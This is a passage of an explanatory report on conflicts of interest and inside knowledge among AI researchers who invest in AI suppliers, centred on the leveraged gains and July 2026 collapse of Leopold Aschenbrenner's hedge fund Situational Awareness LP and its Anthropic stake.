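# AI researchers who invest in AI supply chains: conflicts of interest and inside knowledge

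## What stakes do AI researchers hold, and when is a stake a conflict of interest?

AI labs are the companies and institutes that develop large AI models; OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind are the best known. Many people who work at the labs, or who study the safety of what the labs build, own something whose value depends on how AI develops. Usually it is equity in their own employer. Some also have money in the AI supply chain, meaning the companies that provide what labs run on: chips, memory, chip-making equipment, data centres, rented computing and electricity. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, went on to run a hedge fund, Situational Awareness LP, that bet heavily on such companies. (A hedge fund is a lightly regulated private investment fund for wealthy and institutional investors that may borrow and bet on falling prices.)

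These holdings raise two worries. People close to the labs may learn market-moving information before other investors and trade on it. Their investments may also bias what they tell the public and governments about a technology that few outsiders can judge. Owning the shares is ordinarily legal and is not evidence of bias or of trading on inside information.

### Where a lab's dollar goes

Labs spend most of their money on computing. Epoch AI, a research group, estimated from press reports that Anthropic's expenses for 2025 were about $9.7 billion, including $4.1 billion for computing to train models and $2.7 billion for computing to run them for customers. Together these made up about 70% of the total, and the rest went to staff and everything else. Spending has grown quickly since. Forlini (2026) reported in *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* that Anthropic spent $5.6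 billion on computing in the second quarter of 2026 alone. Josh You estimated in *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* that it spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter.

The 70 cents go first to the companies that rent computing to Anthropic, mainly Amazon, Google and Microsoft. Since May 2026, Anthropic has also signed large deals with SpaceX. Amazon is the example used for this step.

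Amazon's costs vary by data centre, but Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* describes a typical US one with one gigawatt of capacity, roughly the output of a large nuclear reactor. It costs $38 billion up front and $0.9 billion a year to run. Once the up-front cost is spread over the life of the equipment, servers make up 60% of the total. If Amazon rented out its data centres at cost rather than for a profit, about 42 of the 70 cents would go on servers, and much of that to a chip designer such as Nvidia.

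Electricity accounts for about $0.6 billion of the total annual cost of $8.5 billion. This estimate uses Epoch AI's assumptions that power costs 8.34 cents per kilowatt-hour, servers run at 71% of capacity, and cooling and other overheads add 14%. A power producer such as Vistra would therefore receive 7% of the total, or five cents of the lab's original dollar.

Headline figures are most misleading for memory. Epoch AI found that memory made up 63% of the cost of AI chip components at the end of 2025. But that is a share of manufacturing cost, and Nvidia sells its chips for far more than they cost to make. In *NVIDIA’s B200 costs around $6,400 to produce, with memory accounting for half*, Epoch AI estimated a gross margin of around 80% on one leading chip, which implies a price near $32,000. The $2,900 of memory in the chip is about 9% of that price. Analysts at the brokerage Bernstein,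 cited in *How much does a GW of data center capacity actually cost*, thought that memory makers receive roughly 3–4% of the cost of building a data centre. Chip foundries such as TSMC and makers of chip-making equipment such as ASML each receive a similar share. So about two cents of the lab's dollar reach a memory maker such as Micron.

This arithmetic is rough because it applies a 2026 model of a typical building to one company's 2025 accounts, but it gives the right order of magnitude. The cents are a poor guide to what an investor stands to gain, because two cents is a small expense for a lab but amounts to a boom for the memory industry. Spending on AI chip components rose from about $22 billion in 2024 to $52 billion in 2025, and memory accounted for some $20 billion of the increase. Epoch AI also found that four chip designers bought over 90% of the world's high-bandwidth memory,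 which AI chips need, in 2025. With so few buyers, one lab's plans can affect a supplier's share price. Broadcom's shares rose 3% on the day Anthropic's prospectus became public and named Broadcom as its largest infrastructure partner for 2026.

Amazon, Google and Microsoft supply Anthropic, compete with it, buy its products and own part of it. An Anthropic researcher who buys Amazon shares therefore invests in a supplier and competitor of Anthropic, and gains a small additional indirect stake in Anthropic itself.

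### How a researcher can be exposed

Employer equity is by far the largest stake, at least at Anthropic, which listed its shares on the Nasdaq exchange on 19 November 2026 at $83 each. *The millionaires and billionaires minted by Anthropic's record IPO* (Cameron, 2026) reports that employees held around 1.8 billion options to buy shares at an average of $2.91, and over 1.1 billion units of other equity. *Anthropic's IPO is set to make the average employee worth over $40 million* (Fore, 2026) gives an estimated total of $232 billion, or a mean of $44 million for each of 5,300 employees. Early hires raise that mean, and at least 400 of them hold $100 million or more. Staff other than the founders could sell up to 10% of their stock on the first trading day and another 35% after the company reports its 2026 earnings, so even an employee who wants to be rid of the conflict cannot sell everything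 at once.

Researchers can also buy shares or options in suppliers through an ordinary brokerage account, invest in a fund, or run one and take fees and a cut of the profits. A husband or wife may hold the shares instead. In its guidance for officials, the Government of Western Australia classes a conflict through someone close to the official as indirect.

The least obvious exposure is a salary paid for by a donor who holds AI shares. Anthropic's seven co-founders have pledged to give away 80% of their equity, which could be worth more than $100 billion. A safety researcher at a charity funded by such gifts may own no shares and still have a job that depends on the share price.

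Outsiders can see very little of what AI researchers hold. Anthropic had to publish staff equity in its prospectus, but only as totals. Under US law, directors, top executives and very large shareholders of a listed company must report their trades in its shares, but ordinary researchers don't have to. Researchers' brokerage accounts and those of their partners are private, unless one of the couple holds a government post that requires disclosure. Charities often publish their grants, but a donor's portfolio can stay undisclosed.

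Funds' investments are more visible, though not completely. Large investment managers must report certain US-listed holdings in a quarterly 13F filing, due within 45 days of the quarter's end. The journalist Sharon Goldman (2026) used one of these filings in *Why Leopold Aschenbrenner’s AI hedge fund is betting big on power companies* to count nearly 30 holdings at Situational Awareness LP, with about $5.5 billion of exposure. She could not see the fund's foreign investments or short positions (borrowed shares sold in the hope that their price will fall), because 13F filings omit both.

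Research papers list where an author works but often don't disclose the author's other financial interests. *Conflicts of Interest in Published NLP Research 2000-2024* (Bosten and Kleinberg, 2025) examined 58,687 papers on language processing, the field that produced today's chatbots. More than a third of the 2024 papers had an author with an industry affiliation. The field's main professional body, the Association for Computational Linguistics, did not require authors to disclose conflicts of interest, so an academic with a large holding in Nvidia would not have been counted.

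### Shares, options and borrowed money

How strongly a holding influences its owner depends on its form as well as its size. A share is part ownership of a company, and its owner gains or loses as its price rises or falls. A call option is the right to buy a share at a fixed price until a set date. Leverage means investing with borrowed money or derivatives, which are contracts, such as options, whose value depends on the value of something else. Leverage increases both gains and losses.

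Suppose a chip maker's shares trade at $100 and three people each invest $1,000. The first buys shares. The second buys call options, which cost $10 a share and give the right to buy shares at $100. The third borrows another $3,000 and buys $4,000 of shares. The table shows each person's result on the day the options expire, excluding interest and fees.

| Investor | What the $1,000 buys | Price up 20%, to $120 | Price down 20%, to $80 |
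|---|---|---|---|
| Shareholder | 10 shares | Gains $200 (20%) | Loses $200 (20%) |
| Option holder | Options on 100 shares | Gains $1,000 (100%) | Loses $1,000 (100%) |
| Borrower | 40 shares, with a $3,000 loan | Gains $800 (80%) | Loses $800 (80%) |

If the price had stayed at $100, the option holder would still have lost everything, because the right to buy at $100 is worthless when the market price is $100. The borrower would lose everything if the price fell 25%, and the lender would probably force a sale before that.

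Short sellers bet that a share price will fall. They borrow shares, sell them, and hope to buy them back for less. Someone who sells ten borrowed shares at $100 each makes $200 if the price falls to $80 and loses $200 if it rises to $120, with no upper limit on the loss if it keeps rising. Short sellers profit from bad news, so warnings can serve a financial interest just as hype can.

The options that Anthropic gives its staff behave almost like shares, so they are less sensitive to the share price than the options in the table. The right to buy at $2.91 was worth about $80 when the share price was $83, and a 20% fall in the share price would cut that value by about 21%. A bought option with an exercise price near the current share price is much more sensitive. Its expiry date also gives the holder an interest in timing, since someone whose options expire in June would much rather see good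 news in May than in July.

### What makes a stake a conflict

The most careful definition of a conflict of interest comes from medicine, where doctors and drug companies have argued about the subject for decades. The National Academies' *Principles for Identifying and Assessing Conflicts of Interest* (2009) defines it as "a set of circumstances that creates a risk" that a secondary interest will unduly influence professional judgment about a primary one. The primary interest is whatever the job exists to serve, such as honest research or a patient's health. The secondary interest may be money, promotion, fame or a favour to a friend. The committee behind the report thought rules rightly focus on money because it is easier to measure and regulate, though it did not think money more corrupting than the other interests.

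On this definition, a person can have a conflict of interest whether or not it affects their judgment. People told they have one often reply that they would never let money sway them, or that critics should judge the work and not the finances. The committee answered that outsiders can seldom establish motives, that people can be influenced without noticing, and that most of those who rely on a professional's judgment cannot check it, while those who can may do so only after the damage is done. The last point applies especially to AI labs, because much of the evidence about a model is held inside the company.

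The definition's drawback is its breadth. Bosten and Kleinberg treat every company affiliation as a conflict, a reading they call literal and strict, and anyone whose pension tracks the US stock market owns some Nvidia. If everyone has a conflict, the term no longer distinguishes anyone. The committee used the word "unduly", which leaves the line to judgment. In practice, a stake should count as a conflict when other people rely on the holder's judgment, that judgment concerns something that could change the stake's value, and the sum is large enough to matter to the holder. For example, an engineer who owns Micron shares has a conflict when advising a government on memory exports, but hardly when building software for hospitals.

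Public bodies commonly sort conflicts into actual, potential and perceived, as the Victorian Public Sector Commission's *Definition* does for officials in Victoria, Australia. An adviser who owns Nvidia shares has an actual conflict while she drafts advice on chip exports, and a potential one while she works on something unrelated but expects to move to chips next year. If she has sold the shares but colleagues reasonably believe she still owns them, the conflict is perceived. The National Academies' committee disliked the contrast between actual and perceived because it suggests that no real conflict exists until somebody gives in to temptation. The labels are less misleading when they describe the facts of the holding rather than the holder's character.

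A conflict of interest differs from bias, which is an actual tilt in judgment. People can be biased without having money at stake, and when a researcher has both a bias and a stake, the bias may have come first: she may have bought chip shares because she already expected rapid progress in AI. Trading on expertise is not an offence. Markets reward people who read published papers, work out that the next models will need more memory, and buy Micron shares. Insider trading means trading on material nonpublic information in breach of a duty, or passing it on for that purpose. Information is material if a reasonable investor would consider it important in deciding whether to trade. The legal tests are intricate, but insider trading is distinct from a conflict of interest, since a researcher can have a serious conflict without knowing any secrets, or trade illegally on a secret without ever giving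 anyone a slanted opinion.

One remedy is to remove the financial stake from the role. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes a trust of "financially disinterested trustees" who can elect most of the company's board through special shares that have no economic value. Most roles around AI have no such arrangement. Outside evaluators, who test models for dangerous abilities and check a lab's safety practices, are about to become more important. Anthropic said in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* that it plans to embed evaluators from several organisations and give them access to internal data comparable to that of its own risk teams. These evaluators would see the company as an employee does and have a duty to report to people outside it.

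| Role | Likely stake | Judgment at risk | Who could be harmed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lab employee | Equity in the lab, perhaps worth many years' salary | Whether a model is safe to release; whether to raise a concern that could delay it | Users and the public |
| Former employee running a fund | Own savings in the fund, plus fees and a share of profits | What to tell readers and officials about the pace of AI; how to treat a former employer's secrets | People who take the forecasts as disinterested; the former employer; investors on the other side of the trades |
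| Outside safety evaluator | Shares in labs or suppliers, a partner's equity, or a salary from a donor with AI shares | How serious to call a finding, and when to publish it | Governments and the public, who rely on the report; the lab, if the evaluator has bet against it |
| Government adviser | Shares or fund stakes from an earlier job; hopes of a later one | Advice on chip exports, data-centre permits or safety rules | Citizens; companies that compete with the ones the adviser owns |

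## How did a former OpenAI researcher's fund gain and lose billions on AI suppliers?

Situational Awareness LP bet that AI labs would need far more chips, memory, data centres and electricity than investors expected. The bet made money for two years. Borrowing magnified those gains, and then the losses when AI shares fell in July 2026. Lenders demanded cash, so the fund had to sell while prices were low, and it lost about two thirds of its capital in a month.

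### From OpenAI to a hedge fund

Leopold Aschenbrenner graduated from Columbia University as valedictorian at 19. He then worked at the FTX Future Fund, the charitable arm of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, until the exchange collapsed in November 2022. In 2023 he joined OpenAI's "superalignment" team, which studied how people could control AI systems much smarter than themselves.

OpenAI dismissed Aschenbrenner in April 2024, saying he had leaked internal information. Goldman (2025) reports both sides of the dispute in a *Fortune* profile of him. Aschenbrenner said he had shared a brainstorming document about safety and security with three outside researchers for comment, which he called normal practice at OpenAI. He thought the real reason was a memo he wrote warning that the company could not stop foreign spies from stealing its models. OpenAI replied that his security concerns "did not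 lead to his separation".

Two people also told Goldman they had overheard Aschenbrenner at a holiday party telling Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, how many AI chips OpenAI had. Both men denied it through spokespeople, and Aschenbrenner's representative called the account "entirely false". The alleged remark had nothing to do with the dismissal.

In June 2024 Aschenbrenner published a 165-page essay, *Situational Awareness: The Decade Ahead*, and launched a hedge fund with the same name. He argued that AI models improve predictably as labs use more computing power and data. If the trend held, he wrote, it would soon lead to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or surpasses people, and then to far more capable AI. This would require enormous spending on chips, memory and power. He wrote that perhaps a few hundred people understood this, most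 of them in San Francisco and the AI labs. On a podcast released with the essay, he said that if the market priced in AGI the next day, an investor "could maybe make 100x".

The first backers were Patrick and John Collison, who founded the payments company Stripe, and the technology investors Nat Friedman and Daniel Gross. Carl Shulman, a well-known forecaster in AI safety circles who had once worked at Peter Thiel's hedge fund Clarium Capital, became director of research. Aschenbrenner had never invested professionally. According to a spokesperson, he put almost all of his wealth into the fund. Business Insider's *Meet the Gen Z AI whiz* reports that a 2026 filing listed eight employees, four of them investment professionals.

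### What the fund bought

The fund invested in companies that would profit from the AI infrastructure buildout and bet against industries that might fall behind. Its 13F filing for the first quarter of 2025 listed about $459 million of call options on the chip maker Intel. Intel's shares rose that summer after the US government and then Nvidia invested in the company. The fund probably paid far less than $459 million for the options, because a 13F lists an option at the price of the shares it covers. An option that costs $10 and covers a $100 share appears as $100.

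Other early holdings included the chip designer Broadcom and the power producers Vistra and Constellation Energy. Goldman found that by the end of 2025 the largest reported holding was Bloom Energy, which makes fuel cells that generate electricity on site. The fund had also bought shares in CoreWeave, which rents out AI computing, and in several bitcoin miners, including Core Scientific, IREN and Cipher Mining. The miners were relevant to AI because they already had large buildings with power connections, which they could convert into data centres.

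Graham Duncan, who invests in the fund and advises it, told Goldman about a January 2025 trade. The Chinese company DeepSeek had released a cheap and capable model, and AI shares fell because investors thought labs might need fewer chips. Aschenbrenner and Shulman had been following DeepSeek, judged the fall an overreaction, and bought. Duncan has an interest in telling this story, but the advantage he describes required no secret information, because they had paid attention to a private company's published work before most investors did.

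By mid-2026 the fund had large positions in memory makers, including SK Hynix, SanDisk and Micron. It had also sold short software companies such as Salesforce and Intuit, expecting AI to replace their products. The news site The Free Press called this "the opposite of a hedge". A hedge should gain when the main bet loses, but if investors lost faith in AI, the fund would lose on both bets because AI suppliers' shares would fall and the software companies' shares would recover.

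### What $100 became

Goldman reports that the fund gained 47% after fees in the first half of 2025. The market-data site Barchart, citing *The Wall Street Journal*, put the gain at about 270% for January to May 2026 and more than 1,000% since launch. Temkin, in *AI Hedge Fund Situational Awareness May Have Sold Its Public Portfolio*, cites the *Financial Times*'s figure of 439% for the year through June. Combined with the 270% figure, that implies a gain of about 46% in June alone.

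In July the fund lost an estimated 67%. According to Hedgeweek's *Situational Awareness loses 65% in Q3 after leveraged AI bets unravel*, it lost 65% over the whole third quarter but was still up 88.5% for the year to September. This is possible if the fund rose enough beforehand. For example, a 439% gain turns $100 into $539, and a 65% loss then leaves $189.

| Date in 2026 | $100 invested at launch in 2024 | $100 invested on 1 January 2026 | $100 invested on 1 July 2026 |
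|---|---|---|---|
| 1 January | $300 | $100 | – |
| End of May | $1,100 | $370 | – |
| End of June | $1,600 | $539 | $100 |
| End of July | $530 | $178 | $33 |
| End of September | $560 | $189 | $35 |

The launch column is a rough minimum because it is based on a gain of "more than" 1,000%. Someone who invested at launch and never withdrew still had over five times their money after the collapse, but an investor who joined at the start of July would need a 186% gain to get back to $100.

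Most of the more than $20 billion the fund had by June 2026 must have come from later deposits and the gains on them. The fund began with a few hundred million dollars, and even $500 million growing elevenfold comes to only $5.5 billion. The trading firm Jane Street, an investor in the fund, said the losses left its stake flat on the year, as Doherty, Natarajan and Benitez (2026) report in *Jane Street lost $15 billion in its first down month*. The fund as a whole was then up about 80%. Jane Street may have done worse because it added money after January.

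These returns come from letters to investors and from unnamed people who spoke to newspapers, not from published accounts. The figures are consistent, since the reported 439% gain followed by a 65% loss would leave a net gain of 88.7%, almost exactly the 88.5% in the fund's letter.

### How large was it?

Newspapers have given the fund's size as $20 billion, $45 billion and several other sums. Some of these describe its capital, which is what investors would have if the fund sold everything and repaid its loans. Total positions also include whatever the fund bought with borrowed money. A 13F filing shows neither capital nor total positions, because it covers only certain US-listed holdings.

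| Date | Reported capital | Holdings on the 13F |
|---|---|---|
| Launch, 2024 | A few hundred million dollars | – |
| October 2025 | More than $1.5 billion | – |
| End of December 2025 | – | $5.5 billion |
| End of March 2026 | – | $13.68 billion |
| Early June 2026 | More than $20 billion | – |
| End of June 2026 | – | $20.24 billion |
| Peak, July 2026 | $45 billion | – |
| After the July sale | About $10 billion | – |
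| End of September 2026 | – | $1.58 billion |

The $45 billion figure is the hardest to reconcile with the others. Newcomer's *The Abrupt Fall of Situational Awareness Is a Warning Sign* describes it as net asset value, another name for capital. But the fund had $20 billion at the end of May, and June's 46% gain would have raised that to about $30 billion. A 67% loss would then leave the $10 billion that the fund reportedly had after the sale. The $45 billion can also be right only if the fund rose by half in early July before losing 78%, or if the figure includes something besides investors' capital. The commonly reported losses of $30 billion and $35 billion depend on the $45 billion figure. Measured from the end of June, the loss was nearer $20 billion.

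The fund's 13F totals can mislead because they add bets on falling share prices to bets on rising ones. According to *Every Position in Leopold Aschenbrenner's Q1 2026 13F* (2026), $8.46 billion of the $13.68 billion reported for March was the value of shares covered by put options, most of them on large chip companies. A put option is the right to sell a share at a fixed price, so it gains value when the share price falls. Anyone who read the total as $13.68 billion invested in AI therefore mistook more than half of it for bets on rising prices. The puts may have protected chip shares that the fund held elsewhere, but a 13F doesn't show whether they did.

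Between June and September, the holdings reported in the fund's 13F filings fell by 92%, from $20.24 billion to $1.58 billion. The fund was still well up for the year. It had sold most of its listed shares to repay loans, and most of its remaining $10 billion was in private companies, which 13Fs do not cover.

The filings also didn't show how much the fund had borrowed. If it held assets worth three or four times its capital, as newspapers reported, $30 billion of capital would mean $90 billion to $120 billion of positions. The June 13F listed about a fifth of that. The rest may have been in foreign shares, such as SK Hynix in Seoul, or in swaps, contracts with a bank that pay the return on a share without the fund owning it. Alternatively, the leverage may have applied to only part of the fund.

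### The July collapse

Roytburg (2026), citing *The Wall Street Journal*, reports in *The power couple of AI is getting married in Carmel* that Aschenbrenner had leveraged his bets three to four times, "borrowing three to four dollars for every dollar of capital". Those claims differ slightly, because leverage of four times normally means holding assets worth four times capital, which requires borrowing three dollars for each dollar of capital.

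A fund with $100 of capital that borrows $300 can buy $400 of shares. If the shares fall by 17%, they lose $68 in value. The fund still owes $300, so the whole loss comes out of the investors' $100. Ignoring interest, the percentage of capital lost is the leverage multiplied by the percentage fall in price, which here is 4 × 17% = 68%, or about two thirds.

| Fall in share prices | Assets | Loan | Capital left | Assets as a multiple of capital | Sales needed to return to four times |
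|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | $400 | $300 | $100 | 4.0 | None |
| 5% | $380 | $300 | $80 | 4.8 | $60 |
| 10% | $360 | $300 | $60 | 6.0 | $120 |
| 17% | $332 | $300 | $32 | 10.4 | $204 |
| 25% | $300 | $300 | $0 | – | Everything |

Leverage rises as prices fall, because the assets lose value while the loan stays the same size. Banks that lend against shares limit this leverage. When a fund exceeds the limit, they make a margin call, a demand for more cash or collateral. A fund without spare cash has to sell shares. In the example, a 5% fall forces the fund to sell $60 of its remaining $380 in shares to return to four times capital. If the fund is large, its sales push prices down further, which brings another margin call.

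In the second half of July, most of the fund's favourite AI shares fell by more than 30% in two weeks, according to The Free Press, while shares in the software companies it had bet against rose by a similar amount. Investors had begun to doubt that spending on AI infrastructure would pay off, and the chip sector had its worst month since 2002. On 24 July Aschenbrenner wrote to the fund's investors that this was one of the best buying opportunities since early 2025 and invited them to add money from 1 August. Temkin reports that Aschenbrenner did not get the commitments he had hoped for.

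Meanwhile banks were making margin calls, and the fund was selling shares to meet them. Roytburg, citing the *Journal*, reports that rival traders worked out what the fund owned and sold those shares short, expecting it to have to sell more. They cannot have relied on the 13F alone, because the latest one available showed positions at the end of March, and the filing for the end of June was not due until mid-August. How much these traders contributed to the collapse is disputed. S3, a firm that tracks short selling, found that predatory short sellers had not targeted the fund, according to PULSE's *Situational Awareness Not Target of Predatory Shorts, S3 Says* (2026). Falling prices and a large loan were enough to explain the collapse without them.

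On the night of Wednesday 29 July, Aschenbrenner negotiated with the investment firms Citadel and Millennium until well past midnight, while the Collisons spent hours at his offices. Before the market opened on Thursday, Citadel bought most of the fund's listed shares at more than 10% below their market price, and the fund used the money to repay its lenders. Such a discount is very expensive for a fund with large loans. In the example above, an 8% fall in prices followed by a sale at a 10% discount would leave $31 of the original $100.

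The published figures are inconsistent if applied to the whole fund. If its assets had been worth four times its capital, a 30% fall would have wiped out the investors and left the banks $20 short for every $100 of capital. But the fund lost 67% and repaid its loans. Its overall leverage must have been lower than four, or other holdings, such as its private stakes, must have kept their value. Selling shares as prices fell would also have limited the losses.

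Aschenbrenner told investors that Thursday that the fund would stay open, without borrowing or short positions. He compared the week to a bank run and wrote, "I take full responsibility for these events." AI shares rallied once the market learned of the deal. In *Awareness of a Leveraged Situation*, Sosnick (2026) attributes the rally to the removal of a forced seller. Citadel, which had bought shares at a discount, benefited from the rebound that Aschenbrenner's investors missed.

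Semafor's *High-flying hedge fund sells holdings to Citadel after AI losses* (2026) compares the episode to Archegos, an investment firm that collapsed in 2021 after using bank loans to make a few huge bets on shares. Lenders that were slow to act took heavy losses, and Credit Suisse never fully recovered. This time the banks got their money back. Jane Street lost about $15 billion in total in July, though Doherty and colleagues attribute this partly to its own bets in Asia.

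The fund's mistake may have been its borrowing rather than its forecast. Newcomer points out that SanDisk, SK Hynix and CoreWeave were still trading far above their prices of a year earlier, so an investor who held them without a loan had a bad month but could wait. Cliff Asness, who runs the investment firm AQR, wrote "You never go full Kelly" in an email to The Free Press, blaming the size of the bets.

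He was referring to the Kelly criterion, a formula for how much to bet. In its simplest form for shares, the leverage that gives the fastest long-run growth is the expected annual return above the cost of borrowing, divided by the variance of returns. Suppose a group of AI shares has an annual volatility of 40%, which is a variance of 0.16. Leverage of four is then right only for someone who expects the shares to beat the cost of borrowing by 64% a year. A person who thinks AGI is near and the market has missed it might expect that. But if the true figure is 32%, still an excellent return, the best leverage is two, and a fund with leverage of four would grow no faster in the long run than cash. Whether Aschenbrenner used the formula is not public, but it shows how an investor can be right that AI shares will rise and still ruin a fund by being overconfident about how much.

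In August the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates financial markets, subpoenaed large banks for information about the fund's trading. Parmar, Doherty and White (2026) note in *SEC subpoenas Wall Street banks over Situational Awareness* that such an inquiry may end without action and does not mean that the fund is the focus of an investigation. The SEC declined to comment. The fund said it expected regulators to look closely at a high-profile fund with large gains or losses, and promised to cooperate.

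### The Anthropic stake

The fund started with listed companies, but by June 2026 one of its largest positions was in Anthropic, which was still private. It therefore owned part of an AI lab as well as shares in the companies that supply labs. During the collapse, it tried to sell some of its Anthropic stake but could not simply offer it to the highest bidder.

Anthropic had the right to approve transfers of its private shares. This meant that the fund could approach only firms that already held Anthropic stock, according to *Situational Awareness sold its Anthropic stake at a 20% discount* (Dina, 2026), which is based on the *Journal*'s reconstruction of the week. On 29 July the fund contacted the investment firms Sequoia, Greenoaks and XN and the family office of Michael Dell, offering a 20% discount with a 12-hour deadline. It did not tell them that it was also negotiating with Citadel.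 The shares on offer were worth $3.5 billion, according to Roytburg. If that was the value before the discount, the fund was willing to give up $700 million to get cash overnight.

The approach also showed how desperate the fund was. Someone acting for it called David Mann, who runs a family office that owns Anthropic shares. Mann concluded that Aschenbrenner "was being forced to sell". Few people would otherwise sell shares overnight in a company that was worth nearly $1 trillion and preparing to go public.

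Despite Dina's headline, the fund almost certainly kept its Anthropic stake. Roytburg reports that the deal fell through, and Temkin and Business Insider wrote that the fund still had the shares after the sale to Citadel. In November the *Financial Times* estimated the holding at $5 billion.

### A marriage between the fund and the lab

Aschenbrenner married Avital Balwit, chief of staff to Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, in Carmel, California, at the beginning of August 2026. The two had worked together at the FTX Future Fund. A spokesperson for his hedge fund had confirmed to Goldman the previous October that they were engaged.

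This is a conflict of interest by the definition in the previous section, because Balwit works closely with the person who runs Anthropic, and her husband's fund owns shares in Anthropic and has traded shares of AI suppliers. Neither Goldman nor Roytburg reports any evidence that she gave her husband confidential information.

The attempted sale in July shows why safeguards matter. Anthropic could approve or block the sale, and its decision might have determined whether the fund survived. The fund's founder was about to marry Balwit, the chief of staff to Anthropic's chief executive. No published account says who at Anthropic would have made the decision, or that Balwit had any part in it. A company can handle such a conflict by keeping the employee out of the decision and recording that it did so.

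Situational Awareness and Anthropic did not reply when Roytburg asked for comment. Neither appears to have said publicly whether Balwit must step aside from matters that affect the fund, or whether the fund restricts its trading in Anthropic's suppliers. Such rules may well exist, but outsiders cannot assess them.

### Back into the market

The fund resumed trading listed shares in September. At the end of that month it held more than $440 million of SharonAI, an Australian company that rents out AI computing, and smaller stakes in CleanSpark, IREN and others. It also had call options on Nebius, SanDisk, Bloom Energy and a fund of memory companies. Hedgeweek's *Situational Awareness rebuilt AI exposure ahead of October selloff* lists these positions and reports that SharonAI fell by 58% in October, IREN by 41% and Nebius by 35%.

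If the fund kept all its SharonAI shares through October, it lost at least $255 million on them, about 2.5% of its capital. It may have sold shares before the price fell, or bought more. The 13F shows only what the fund held on 30 September, and it did not become public until mid-November. The 88.5% gain for the year also runs only through 30 September, so it does not include October.

In November Aschenbrenner was talking to banks and investors about a relaunch, informally called "Situational Awareness 2.0". Hedgeweek's *Aschenbrenner plots Situational Awareness relaunch* reports that he was considering raising new money in 2027 and borrowing again, four months after telling investors he had stopped. Neither plan was final. JPMorgan had withdrawn its lending after July. Jefferies, one of the banks he approached, had earlier refused to work with the fund over worries about its hedging. The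 fund had grown to about 30 staff and was looking for a chief risk officer.

Anthropic's listing on 19 November made the remaining stake much easier to sell, at least in principle. The stake was worth an estimated $5 billion, nearly half of a fund of a little over $10 billion. Aschenbrenner told investors in a letter that about 70% of the portfolio was in public companies after the listing and 30% in private ones, so Anthropic probably made up most of the public part. Hedgeweek reports that he might reduce the holding, though he thought Anthropic was good value at its listing price. It also reports that he promised to put more weight on avoiding catastrophic losses.

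His forecasts had not become more cautious. In the letter, he predicted "full-on superintelligence in 2028" and expected Nvidia to lose the advantages that protect it from competitors (Dina, 2026, *Aschenbrenner investor letter sees ‘full-on superintelligence in 2028’*).

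## What do people in AI labs know before the market does, and is it worth money?

Lab staff learn things that would move share prices if they were public. The most valuable are specific and short-lived, such as an unannounced contract with a small supplier. Aschenbrenner had published his view that AI would keep improving and would need enormous amounts of computing, and he built his fund on that much broader belief. His returns do not show that he knew more than other investors, because borrowing and a rising sector could have produced most of them.

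### Four kinds of knowledge

Most of what a lab employee might trade on concerns computing contracts, training results, release plans or the general direction of the technology. The table's entries are rough judgments because labs do not publish who has access to what.

| What staff know | Shares it could move | When it goes stale | Who knows it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computing contracts: the supplier, the size, the delivery dates | The supplier, especially a small one; to a lesser extent makers of its chips and memory | On announcement, often weeks or months after talks begin | Dozens of negotiators, engineers and lawyers at the lab, plus people at the supplier and its banks |
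| Training results: whether a larger model improved as much as expected | Suppliers as a group; software companies the model could replace | Within months, when the model comes out or a rival gets the same result | Dozens to hundreds of researchers |
| Release plans: date, price and abilities | Competitors and companies whose products the model could replace | Within days or weeks | Hundreds, including outside testers and business partners |
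| Where the technology is going | The whole supply chain, over years | Gradually, as outsiders come to agree | Thousands, and anyone who reads what they write |

Advance knowledge of a contract is the easiest to trade on because a contract means future revenue for a particular company. Trading on training results takes more reasoning. Labs buy more computing power because larger models have generally been better, so a disappointing training run could lead a lab to postpone its next data centre, which would reduce orders for chips and memory.

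Good results can be harder to interpret. If researchers found a way to train an equally good model with a tenth of the computing, their lab might buy fewer chips, or AI might become so cheap that customers would use far more of it and the lab would buy more. Investors had this disagreement about DeepSeek in January 2025. Someone who knew of such a breakthrough a month early would still have no clear idea whether to buy or sell Nvidia stock.

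Release plans matter more to companies whose products a model could replace than to suppliers, which have usually sold the computing power long before the model comes out. For example, a model that prepares tax returns well would be bad for Intuit.

The labs' sense of where AI is heading is hardly a secret. A longtime specialist in AI governance told Goldman that Aschenbrenner's essay packaged what was "already common wisdom inside frontier AI labs". Such knowledge is worth money only while investors outside the labs haven't heard it or don't believe it.

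### What one contract was worth

On 24 August 2026 RUM Group, which owns the video platform Rumble and the cloud company Northern Data, disclosed a six-year contract to supply about $13.7 billion of AI computing. The filing described the buyer only as an "unaffiliated U.S.-based third party cloud customer" (RUM Group, 2026). Three weeks later the news site The Information reported that the buyer was Anthropic. Neither company had confirmed this when Aslam (2026) wrote *Anthropic is the $13.7 billion GPU customer in Trump-linked RUM Group's deal*, which gives the contract's terms and the share prices around it.

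| Date in 2026 | RUM Group's closing price | Value of $10,000 invested before the deal |
|---|---|---|
| Before the deal | $9.05 | $10,000 |
| 25 August | $10.23 | $11,300 |
| 11 September | $7.17 | $7,920 |

Advance knowledge of the contract was therefore worth about 13% to someone who sold within days, but anyone who kept the shares until 11 September lost 21%. The contract had obvious weaknesses. RUM Group had not yet raised the money to build the site in Maysville, Georgia, or to buy the chips, and it had to deliver even if it couldn't. The customer could also decline the last third of the order if it disliked the delivery date. A lab employee might know that a contract is coming and still misjudge whether the supplier can fulfill it.

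A contract's effect on a supplier's share price depends as much on the size of the supplier as on the size of the contract, so leaks about small suppliers are the ones to worry about. Aslam's figures imply that RUM Group had about 280 million Class A shares, worth some $2.6 billion before the deal. The contract was worth more than five times that. Broadcom, a far larger supplier, gained only 3% when Anthropic's prospectus named it.

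Some of the largest deals involve companies whose shares the public cannot yet buy. On 26 August Anthropic agreed to pay the London company Nscale $45 billion over six years for computing in West Virginia (Stanciuc 2026, *Anthropic signs $45B compute deal with Britain's Nscale*). That averages almost $1.9 billion a quarter, compared with Nscale's revenue of roughly $100 million in a recent quarter. Nscale was preparing to list in the US within weeks, so early knowledge of the deal would have helped anyone deciding whether to invest before the listing.

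Staff at other companies also had that kind of knowledge. Microsoft had signed a letter of intent for the same site in March and withdrew during the summer. Employees of Microsoft and Nscale could have known about the withdrawal before outsiders did, and the supplier's staff must have known about the new tenant.

### When labs own part of their suppliers

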